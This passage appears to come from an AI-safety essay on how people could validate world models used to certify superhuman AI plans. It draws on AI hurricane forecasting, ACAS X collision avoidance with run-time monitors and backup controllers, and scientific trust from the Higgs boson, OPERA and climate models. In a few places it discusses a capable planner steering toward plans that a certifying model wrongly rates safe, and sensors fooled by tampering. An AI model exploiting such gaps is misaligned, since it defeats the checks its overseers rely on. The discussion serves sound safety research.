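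The lead has since grown at long range. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that the DeepMind model's track errors up to 6 September 2026 were as much as 30% lower than those of the official five-day forecasts, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In October, the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. It predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast did, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

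These track forecasts are a counterexample to the broad claim that people cannot assess superhuman outputs. No forecaster could have produced them unaided, but anyone with a map and the storm's recorded positions can confirm that they were better.

### What forecasters know about the model

Lowry told Meszaros that "we don't know why they might get a forecast right" or why they might get one wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made forecasters a little uncomfortable.

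The forecasters do know some of the models' weaknesses. The DeepMind model's predicted track can jump from one run to the next, as it did before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026. ECMWF's learned model predicts storms that are far too weak, partly because its grid is too coarse to represent a storm's core. The center therefore blends learned and physics-based models, and its forecasters change the official track gradually. But they learned about these weaknesses from earlier storms, and this knowledge does not help them predict a failure that has not happened yet.

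In a few hours, the language model Claude Fable 5 designed, programmed and trained a correction for the second weakness (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-TC*). One scientist had specified the goal, the permitted data and the scoring method. The first version was overcomplicated, so the scientist told Claude to simplify it, and the simpler version was no less accurate. Claude trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024, and people checked its results on 70 storms from 2025.

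On those storms, the average error in maximum wind speed fell from 28.9 knots to 10.8, close to the DeepMind model's 10.2. For storms that strengthened rapidly, it fell from 71.1 knots to 20.9, although the corrected forecasts, like the official ones, were still nearly 20 knots too low on average. People accepted an AI-built model because it passed a test they had set, which is close to what advocates of empirical testing have in mind. But the test provides the least evidence about the worst storms, since every Category 5 data point in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific came from one of two storms.

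### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines gray swans as plausible extreme events that nobody has observed. Sun and colleagues (2025) created an artificial version of this problem in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* to test whether a learned model could forecast a gray swan. They trained one version of the FourCastNet model on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

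The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. A third kind, trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin, kept some skill in that basin, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

The equal scores are the most worrying result for a world model used in certification. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a model can be useless for the strongest of them and still have an excellent average score. Testers without Category 5 storms to test on would have had no reason to prefer either version. The result for single basins is more encouraging, because it suggests that a model can learn from other regions how to forecast an event that is new to one region.

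### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in real forecasts. They counted a reading as a record if it was more extreme than everything measured at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

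The learned models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, when scored on all the data, but HRES beat every learned model on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

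Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in Zhang and colleagues' study each give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of what might happen. Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will reach 30 degrees and a 10% chance that it will reach 40, and the record is 38. The average is

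0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31

A model that outputs 31 has made the best forecast by its own measure, but readers would not learn from it that 40 is a risk. A single run of a physics-based model could show 40 because it describes one possible day.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possibilities. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records over land were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, while WeatherNext 2 predicted nearly the right number.

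This is good evidence for the newer models, although it covers one kind of extreme in one year. Some of the older models may also have been better than they looked. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts by how much information they contain after the best statistical correction. For example, a forecast that is always five degrees too low on the hottest days is still useful to someone who knows to add five degrees. By this score, two of the models that Zhang and colleagues had tested were generally more informative than HRES, even at record-breaking thresholds.

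Scoring forecasts by results may not avoid the need for expert judgement. Everyone in this dispute could see what the weather had done, but they reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about what to score.

It also does not overturn Sun and colleagues' result. A record temperature for one place in May can be ordinary there in July, or further south. WeatherNext 2 had probably trained on plenty of comparable heat, whereas the training data for the reduced version of FourCastNet included no comparable storm from any region.

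The newer models still have trouble forecasting the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, predicted positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. Even after further training on other data, its wind speeds stayed close to those in ERA5, which are too low for cyclones. *DaYu-TC* (2026) adds a finer regional model to a global one and reports that this cut wind errors by 22% to 33% on 16 storms.

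### How many trials a rare failure takes

The rule of thumb for ruling out an error rate follows from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through N trials without failing is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pN), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is

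p ≈ 3/N

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

The National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. If none of them had failed badly, and if they had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad failures would have been about 3/240, or 1.25%. At 240 forecasts a season, it would take 12,500 seasons to accumulate three million.

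The forecasts were not independent, because the same 13 storms produced all of them and a model that misjudges a storm on Monday will often misjudge it on Tuesday. If each storm counts as one trial, a perfect season shows only that the failure rate is below about 21%. Large datasets can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that one extreme event can count many times across neighbouring locations. If an average heatwave accounted for 1,000 of their 162,751 heat records, the dataset would contain about 163 independent events. Success on all of them would show that a model's failure rate is below 1.8%, not below 1 in 54,000.

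The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms could have passed three million independent trials in ordinary weather and would still have failed on the next Category 5 storm.

### Which advantages of forecasting would carry over

Feedback in forecasting is fast and frequent, and for some certifying models it could be even faster. A model that predicts the state of a power grid every four seconds would make three million predictions in 139 days, though successive predictions would be far from independent. For a model of a drug's effects, however, a single result might take decades.

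People can also measure the outcome. Satellites and aircraft locate a hurricane whether or not the forecast was right, and forecasters don't have to worry that the storm only appears to be there. The same is true of the temperature of a power line, but not of the diamond in the SmartVault, which may appear to be in place when it is gone. Forecasters also have physics-based models, which tend to make different mistakes from machine-learned ones. Such models are available for power grids and bridges, but much less so for a new theory of disease.

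A bad hurricane forecast can kill people, but forecasters issue a new one six hours later and have learned from thousands of misses. People want a certifying model for decisions where learning from repeated errors would do too much harm. Testing the model before it certifies anything could reduce the risk, as ECMWF did when it ran AIFS four times a day before putting it into operation. Grid operators, for example, could have the model predict the effects of their own decisions for a year and compare the predictions with what happened. This would be worth doing, but the record would cover only the kinds of action that people take. A superhuman system's most valuable plans would be unlike those actions, just as the Category 5 storms were unlike anything in the reduced training data.

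The condition least likely to carry over from weather forecasting is that the atmosphere does not react to the forecast. A warning may empty a city, but it does not move the hurricane. A certifying model's predictions help decide what happens next, and a capable planner tends to find the plans that the model wrongly rates as safe, so the situations that arise are concentrated where the model is wrong.

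## The record of aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft, unlike a hurricane, may change course because of a forecast. A system that warns pilots of collisions therefore has to account for the effects of its own advice, as a certifying model would. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed one such system, ACAS X, by having a computer optimise the advice. The advice covers far too many situations for anyone to review one by one, but regulators approved the system based on models much simpler than the airspace.

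ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, the system large airliners carry now. TCAS instructs pilots to climb or descend when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The risk of mid-air collisions has fallen by 90%, partly because of TCAS, according to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current. ACAS X has no such record yet because it will not enter service until the 2030s at the earliest, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The evidence for it comes from simulations, tests and proofs.

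### From a model to a table of advice

*Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, by Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes the basic approach. People supply models of the aircraft, the sensors and the behaviour of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), and a computer works out what advice to give and when.

A Markov decision process describes a problem by its possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and the penalty or reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In ACAS X, a state includes the aircraft's relative positions and speeds and the previous advice. The actions are the instructions the pilot might receive. ACAS X assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each instruction.

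Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and an instruction costs 10. In a certain state just before the end, doing nothing leads to a near collision 5% of the time, for an expected cost of 50. An instruction to climb reduces the chance to 1%, so its expected cost is

10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20

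The table's entry for this state is therefore "climb", with a cost of 20. From another state one step earlier, waiting leads to the first state 30% of the time and otherwise to safety, so waiting costs 0.30 × 20 = 6 on average. An immediate instruction would cost at least 10, so the entry for this earlier state is "wait".

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, reported that the full calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produced a delay like the one in this example, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher. In a simplified version, the table also gave no advice in the last five seconds, because pilots in that model always took exactly five seconds to respond and advice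 that late was useless. The real version allows for a wide range of response times.

People could explain both oddities by going back to the model. That was not always possible with TCAS, because engineers wrote its logic by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) notes that the logic contains rules "whose justification has been lost."

### Thirty billion hours of simulated flight

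Advice that is optimal in a model can still be bad in real traffic. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that advice optimised for pilots who always respond can become less safe when pilots behave differently.

The designers replayed radar recordings of real encounters. Near collisions are too rare for them to estimate the risk from recordings alone, so they also used an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. Analysts estimate from radar data how often, for example, a descending aircraft levels off at a given altitude. A program then generates new encounters in which such events occur at the same frequencies.

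EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a European encounter model based on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. Some of the recorded pilots had been following TCAS instructions, so the analysts removed the effect of those instructions where the data showed them. They then simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots obeyed, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was 16% to 24% greater than that of TCAS. When one pilot did not obey, it was about 47% greater. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions than TCAS.

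The simulations cover 2,500 times as many hours as the radar data, but the extra hours add no information about how aircraft behave. EUROCONTROL did not explicitly model future traffic, and it recommended monitoring the system in service for risks that the tests missed.

The tests exposed a gap in the optimiser's model, which did not include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early version of the system issued 38% more alerts than TCAS during those approaches. The FAA also planned a flight test for 2013, in which an aircraft with a prototype would fly staged encounters, some with deliberate blunders.

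### Proving when an instruction is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table against a separate model that they had written for the purpose. They counted it as a near collision if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their main assumptions were:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
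- The pilot's own aircraft also keeps a straight horizontal course, but its vertical speed can change.
- The pilot begins to obey a first instruction within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.
- ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft.

For each instruction, they derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which the pilot can obey in any permitted way without a near collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot stays level for five seconds and then obeys, gaining 100 feet takes about another 5.6 seconds, so the instruction must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are 500 feet apart.

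But the model also allows for a pilot who accelerates downwards at up to a third of gravity during the delay. The aircraft then takes nearly 30 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder. The proof covers this pilot too, so it cannot certify many instructions that would nearly always work.

A formula that suited the proof was too slow for billions of checks, so the researchers wrote a second description of each region and proved it equivalent to the first. This step mattered because all the verified models rely on how people define the safe region, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out.

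They then checked the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 points on its grid. With a three-second delay, 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but another instruction was. The other 97.7% includes points where no instruction was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

Many of the counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X can correct its first instruction. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore verified a second kind of region, in which the first instruction only has to leave time for a later one to prevent the near collision. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

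Some of the advice was plainly bad. In one situation, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 33 feet per second towards an intruder 600 feet above it that was descending at 25 feet per second. The two would pass 20 seconds later. Without advice, the pilot's aircraft would have climbed 660 feet and the intruder would have descended 500, leaving 560 feet between them. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off after about 68 feet and been only 32 feet below the intruder when they met. Only a later correction could have prevented the near collision.

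The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version. The 2015 study traced a similar case largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates. They also received the counterexamples for use in stress tests.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. ACAS X interpolates between grid points, and they did not check the values in between. They also left out sensor errors and the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close.

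### Monitors and backup controllers

A proof about an intruder that flies straight no longer applies once the intruder turns. A run-time monitor can detect this by comparing each new observation with what the model predicts. An intruder descending at 25 feet per second should be 25 feet lower a second later, and if it isn't, something in the model is wrong.

To trust a monitor, people need to know that it observes every variable the proof depends on, and they need to set its tolerance well. If the tolerance is smaller than the sensor error, the monitor will raise constant false alarms, and if it is too large, it will miss real departures from the model. Even a well-tuned monitor can detect only what its sensors show, so it would miss the copied diamond in the SmartVault.

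Jeannin and colleagues proposed a related check, in which software would compare each piece of advice with the safe regions and, if necessary, replace it with advice that is provably safe. This would give strong guarantees when the model's assumptions hold, but it would require another component in the aircraft.

In the simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-understood backup takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. People have to trust the backup and the rule for switching to it, but not the complicated controller.

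The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. The researchers apply the same logic to moments when ACAS X issues no advice. The system can issue new advice every second, so issuing none now is safe only if some instruction would still be safe one second later.

The backup also needs a model that stays true when the main one fails. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) proved safe regions for intruders that can manoeuvre freely within set limits. A backup based on these regions could still work after an intruder broke the straight-line assumption. The model must place some limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

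Sometimes no safe backup exists. Between 11 billion and 14 billion points on the ACAS X grid had no provably safe instruction, even allowing for a later correction. Refusing to make the drug is an easy backup for an AI system that designs drugs, but switching everything off would itself cause harm if the system runs a power grid.

*Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) proposed a different way to limit trust. An optimiser adjusts the settings of an avoidance system whose logic people already accept, but only within the range for which they trust it.

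### A collision below the cut-off altitude

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. TCAS "worked as designed" and alerted the airliner's crew to nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It did not instruct them to climb or descend, because it gives no such instructions below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers chose that cut-off to limit nuisance alerts.

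ACAS Xa has the same cut-off. In the investigators' simulations, lowering it to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA study whether it can safely lower the cut-off.

Proving that every ACAS X instruction is safe would not have helped at an altitude where the system gives no instructions. A narrow model is easier to validate because people have decided what it can leave out, but they can get that decision wrong too.

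### Why people could validate this model

The physics is simple and well known, since future positions follow from present positions, speeds and accelerations. Most of the other assumptions are numbers that pilots and engineers can dispute, such as the five-second delay, and radar provides plenty of data on how aircraft fly. A near collision is defined by measurable distances, so nobody has to work out which variable in the model represents harm. Intruders are not trying to cause a collision, but Cleaveland and colleagues' proofs would apply even to one that was, as long as it stayed within the assumed limits. Such limits are much harder to state for a superhuman system that can act through software or people.

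The model also has very few variables. The grid has seven dimensions, and the number of points is the product of the number of values in each:

45 × 25 × 25 × 33 × 101 × 187 × 37 ≈ 649 billion

Checking all the points took about eight days on 480 processor cores. A second intruder would add another altitude, vertical speed, distance, closing speed and angle. At the same resolution, this would multiply the number of points by about 786 million, and the check would take the same computers some 17 million years. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos similarly warn in *Collision Avoidance Using Partially Controlled Markov Decision Processes* that the optimisation becomes exponentially harder as variables are added. Symbolic proofs can avoid listing every case, but people then have to find a simple description of what is safe, as researchers did for two aircraft.

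Learned components make checking harder still. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, counts about 50 verified safety-related properties of these networks. One is that the system should not alert the pilot when an intruder is distant and much slower. But a collision can result from a series of decisions that each look reasonable, and the paper still treats it as an open question whether anyone can verify the safety of such a system, even in principle. Safe regions may help because they reduce a question about the whole future flight to a condition on the present state, and researchers have adapted them for checking networks.

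ACAS X is good evidence against the claim that a certifying model must be as complex as the system or the world. A model of two aircraft and a pilot's reaction time was enough to find dangerous advice in a table that nobody could have read. ACAS X is much weaker evidence that people could validate a model written by a superhuman AI, because people chose every variable in the model used here and knew what each one meant.

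## How scientists come to trust results and models that no individual can check

One engineer could understand the whole of the basic aircraft model behind ACAS X, but much of science is too big for one person to check. Thousands of physicists sign a single paper, some proofs are too long for any mathematician to check with confidence, and a climate model can contain several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi model ensembles in climate science*). Scientists often have good reason to trust such work anyway. If the arrangements that justify their trust also worked for an AI-built world model, no single person would have to understand all of it.

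### Knowing things on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A patient, for example, can trust a cardiologist because of the cardiologist's training, without having the medical evidence behind the diagnosis. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is far more relevant evidence than anyone could master.

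Scientists depend on each other for results they cannot check alone. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs for 47 usable events. One of the physicists told him that many of the authors would not know where a given number in the paper came from. The authors were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

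He added two points that matter for world models. The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and bias does less damage among peers than between an expert and a layman, because peers can test an argument instead of just accepting it.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig went further and argued that scientists must trust each other's character. They need colleagues who are honest, competent, careful and aware of their own limits. He did not think fear of exposure could replace this trust, because reviewers and repeat experiments catch too few frauds.

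A main reply is that the trust need not be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described evidence that a layman can use, such as an expert's interests, credentials and past record. For example, people who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still check an astronomer's prediction by watching the sky on the day. Goldman also warned against counting how many people agree with an expert, because followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence to the guru's own word.

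Hardwig's defenders answer that scientists often lack enough evidence of this kind about a particular colleague. Both sides have a point, and large collaborations partly avoid the dispute by arranging the work so that one person's mistake or dishonesty is unlikely to decide the result.

### How physicists came to believe in the Higgs boson

The Higgs boson decays almost instantly, so detectors can't record it directly. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collided protons and recorded the particles that came out, such as pairs of photons. Other processes also produce photon pairs, so the evidence for the Higgs was a small surplus of pairs with a particular combined mass.

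Two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. Their detectors are at different points on the same accelerator ring. ATLAS measures the energy of photons with lead and liquid argon, while CMS uses lead tungstate crystals. A fault in the crystals could have produced a false surplus of events in CMS, but would not have produced one at the same mass in ATLAS. ATLAS published a mass of 126.0 gigaelectronvolts and CMS published 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The two experiments still shared the accelerator, much of the theory and some simulation software, so they were not completely independent.

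CMS also blinded its analysis. Analysts must decide which collisions to discard, and someone who can see a bump forming may favour the choices that make it grow. The collaboration therefore approved and fixed its methods before anyone looked at the part of the new data where the signal might appear.

The threshold for claiming a discovery was five sigma. This means that if there were no new particle, chance alone would produce a surplus at least this large about once in 3.5 million tries. It is not the probability that the particle doesn't exist. The threshold is strict partly because physicists look in many places. A three-sigma surplus has a chance of about 1 in 740 in any one place, but in a search of 100 independent places the chance of finding at least one is

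1 − (1 − 1/740)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

At five sigma, the same search gives a false alarm about once in 35,000 tries.

Two detectors would not have been enough without the threshold. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest surplus of photon pairs near 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. By August 2016, the surplus had disappeared as more data came in. Apparently both detectors had worked properly and the surplus had arisen by chance in each.

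### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, about 730 kilometres away, had arrived some 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result had a significance of six sigma, and the team had blinded the analysis by using out-of-date timing corrections until the end. It passed two of the tests that the Higgs boson discovery would pass the following year.

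It was wrong. A significance level accounts for chance and for the measurement errors the team has thought of, but not for a fault that nobody suspects.

Outsiders had good reason to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had travelled faster than light by the fraction OPERA measured, about one part in 40,000, they would have arrived four years before it. Those neutrinos had much lower energies than OPERA's, so the comparison was not decisive.

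Critics suspected that the effect came from the statistical method for matching neutrinos to the original proton pulses, which had lasted about ten microseconds. The team then repeated the measurement with pulses from CERN only three nanoseconds long, and 20 neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the critics' explanation, but the second measurement used the same clocks and cables, so it had the same timing error.

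The team found that error by checking the timing system link by link. A fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal to the experiment's main clock was not fully plugged in. This weakened the light, so the receiver took longer to trigger. The signal was delayed by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. A faulty oscillator had offset about 15 nanoseconds of this error.

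Old data from a neighbouring detector, LVD, showed how long the fault had lasted. Some cosmic-ray particles had crossed both LVD and OPERA, and the difference between the two recorded times was off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011. In May 2012, OPERA and three other experiments in the laboratory timed a new beam of neutrinos, and all four got results consistent with the speed of light.

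The safeguards that worked were an independent clock, rival experiments and people who knew what each cable was supposed to do. The team also published its doubts along with its result and asked others to look for a mistake. Blinding, the sigma threshold and repeating the measurement with the same equipment did not help.

Physicists also had a strong reason to look for a mistake, because almost every one of them thought the result was impossible. If the loose cable had moved a measurement 60 nanoseconds towards the value everyone expected, far fewer people would have looked for the fault. People would likewise be less likely to look for an error in a world model if it made a plan look ordinary and safe.

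### Why agreement with data does not single out a model

A climate model makes thousands of predictions about a system that nobody can isolate. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of an open natural system, meaning one that unmeasured or outside influences can affect. By "verify" they meant establish that the model is true, which is much harder than showing that it is good enough for some use. When a prediction fails, the cause may be the theory, the input data or an unnoticed assumption. When it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might have predicted the same thing.

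Groundwater, one of their subjects, is a simple example. When water flows steadily through uniform ground, its level depends on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily the ground lets water through. A model that doubles both quantities predicts the same level in every well, but the water in that model moves twice as fast, and so does any poison dissolved in it. No number of water-level measurements can show which model is right, though tracking a dye released into the ground could.

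Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that agreement with observations can support a model only to a degree. This does not rule out certification, because a sound overapproximation doesn't have to single out the true model. If groundwater could flow at either of two speeds, a proof that a well stays clean at both would be valid whichever speed is right. But the proof can cover the faster flow only if someone has realised that it is possible.

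### Reviewing a climate model by its parts

A global climate model combines separate modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. Many processes, such as cloud formation, happen on scales too small for the model's grid, so scientists represent them with simplified sub-models called parameterisations. Specialists can test each parameterisation against measurements and theory. Modellers then tune the whole model by adjusting uncertain values so that the results fit observations better.

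The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this modularity is misleading. O'Loughlin (2023) explains their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The parts affect each other continuously while the model runs, and modellers design new parts to work with the existing ones. Modellers also add kludges, improvised fixes that improve the results although nobody fully understands their limits, and later parts come to depend on these fixes.

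Suppose one part of a climate model makes clouds too bright, which cools the simulated planet, and modellers compensate by making the sea ice too dark. If a specialist then corrects the clouds, the planet becomes too warm, and the correction seems to be at fault. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that scientists can't say how far each part is responsible for a model's successes and failures. If they are right, checking each part separately would not be enough for a complicated world model either.

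O'Loughlin replies that scientists often do trace errors to particular parts. In a 1995 study, some of 15 models wrongly implied that the ocean carried heat northward across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones in the calculation, and the heat then flowed in the right direction. More recently, scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran one model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made it too warm, and they traced the main cause to its clouds.

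O'Loughlin also thinks Lenhard and Winsberg partly mistook a social problem for a technical one. Their examples of failure came from comparisons of many models. One early comparison involved 31 modelling groups, whose models differed in many ways, and the people who understood each model worked at different institutions. He recommends comparing three or four models with their developers present, predicting errors before looking at the results, and keeping a list of past errors and their causes.

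CESM2, an American climate model, simulated an ice age far colder than the evidence suggests. Indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of ocean sediments, indicates that the real cooling was between 4.4 and 6.8 degrees. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) replaced the model's cloud schemes with older ones, one at a time, in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*.

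| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Eventual warming if CO₂ doubles (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| New cloud schemes | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Older turbulence scheme | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Older cloud microphysics | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older ice-formation scheme | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| All older cloud schemes | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| New schemes, repaired | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Restoring all the older schemes reduces the cooling by 2.7 degrees. Restoring only the ice-formation scheme reduces it by 3.1, only the microphysics by 2.7, and only the turbulence scheme by 0.1. These separate effects add up to 5.9 degrees, more than twice the effect of restoring all the schemes together. Lenhard and Winsberg are therefore right that the cooling can't be neatly divided among the parts.

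Even so, Zhu and colleagues traced the fault to the new microphysics code, which inappropriately capped the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Removing the cap and calculating the microphysics in shorter time steps produced the repaired version. Scientists could recognise the cap as a mistake because they knew what ice crystals were and why clouds should be able to contain more of them.

CESM2 and the repaired version both reproduced the warming of the twentieth century well, although they differ by about two degrees on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the original may have overestimated both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from air pollution, so that the errors cancelled. Comparison with the ice age exposed the problem because the climate was very different then and evidence of it happened to survive.

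### The models that warmed too fast

Other climate models besides CESM2 also had a high sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Modelling groups run the same experiments in coordinated rounds, and the sixth round, CMIP6, supplied the models for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 27% of the CMIP6 models were more sensitive than the most sensitive model of the previous round.

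The IPCC had usually treated all models as equally credible and averaged them, a practice known as model democracy. This time it used three studies that weighted the models by how well they matched past warming, and combined the results with a simple climate model fitted to other evidence. This reduced the projected warming over the rest of the century by 15% to 29%, depending on emissions, compared with a plain average.

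The Carbon Brief guest article proposed a simpler screen for other researchers, based on the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Researchers would leave out models with a response below 1.4 or above 2.2 degrees, about 40% of them, except when studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Regional studies may also need the hot models, because a model's global warming is not always a good guide to regional changes, as WMO's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024) reports.

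This was a good use of outside evidence to overrule a group of sophisticated models, but scientists now disagree about the standard used to judge them. Scientists usually plot each model's past warming against its transient response, draw a line through the points, and read off the response that matches the real world's past warming. This method can mislead if natural fluctuations made the real world unusually cool for a while, or if all the models share an error.

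Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* that natural fluctuations had biased earlier estimates downwards. They filtered out the fluctuations, added satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, and estimated a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6 degrees. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) used temperatures up to 2024 and obtained 1.28 to 2.33 degrees, close to the IPCC's range.

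The choice changes which models look credible. The French model IPSL-CM6A-LR, for which Boardman and colleagues list a response of 2.32 degrees, fails the 2022 screen but falls within Gyuleva and colleagues' range. The Japanese model MIROC6, at 1.55 degrees, passes the 2022 screen but falls outside that range. CESM2, at 2.06 degrees, passes both tests despite the fault in its clouds.

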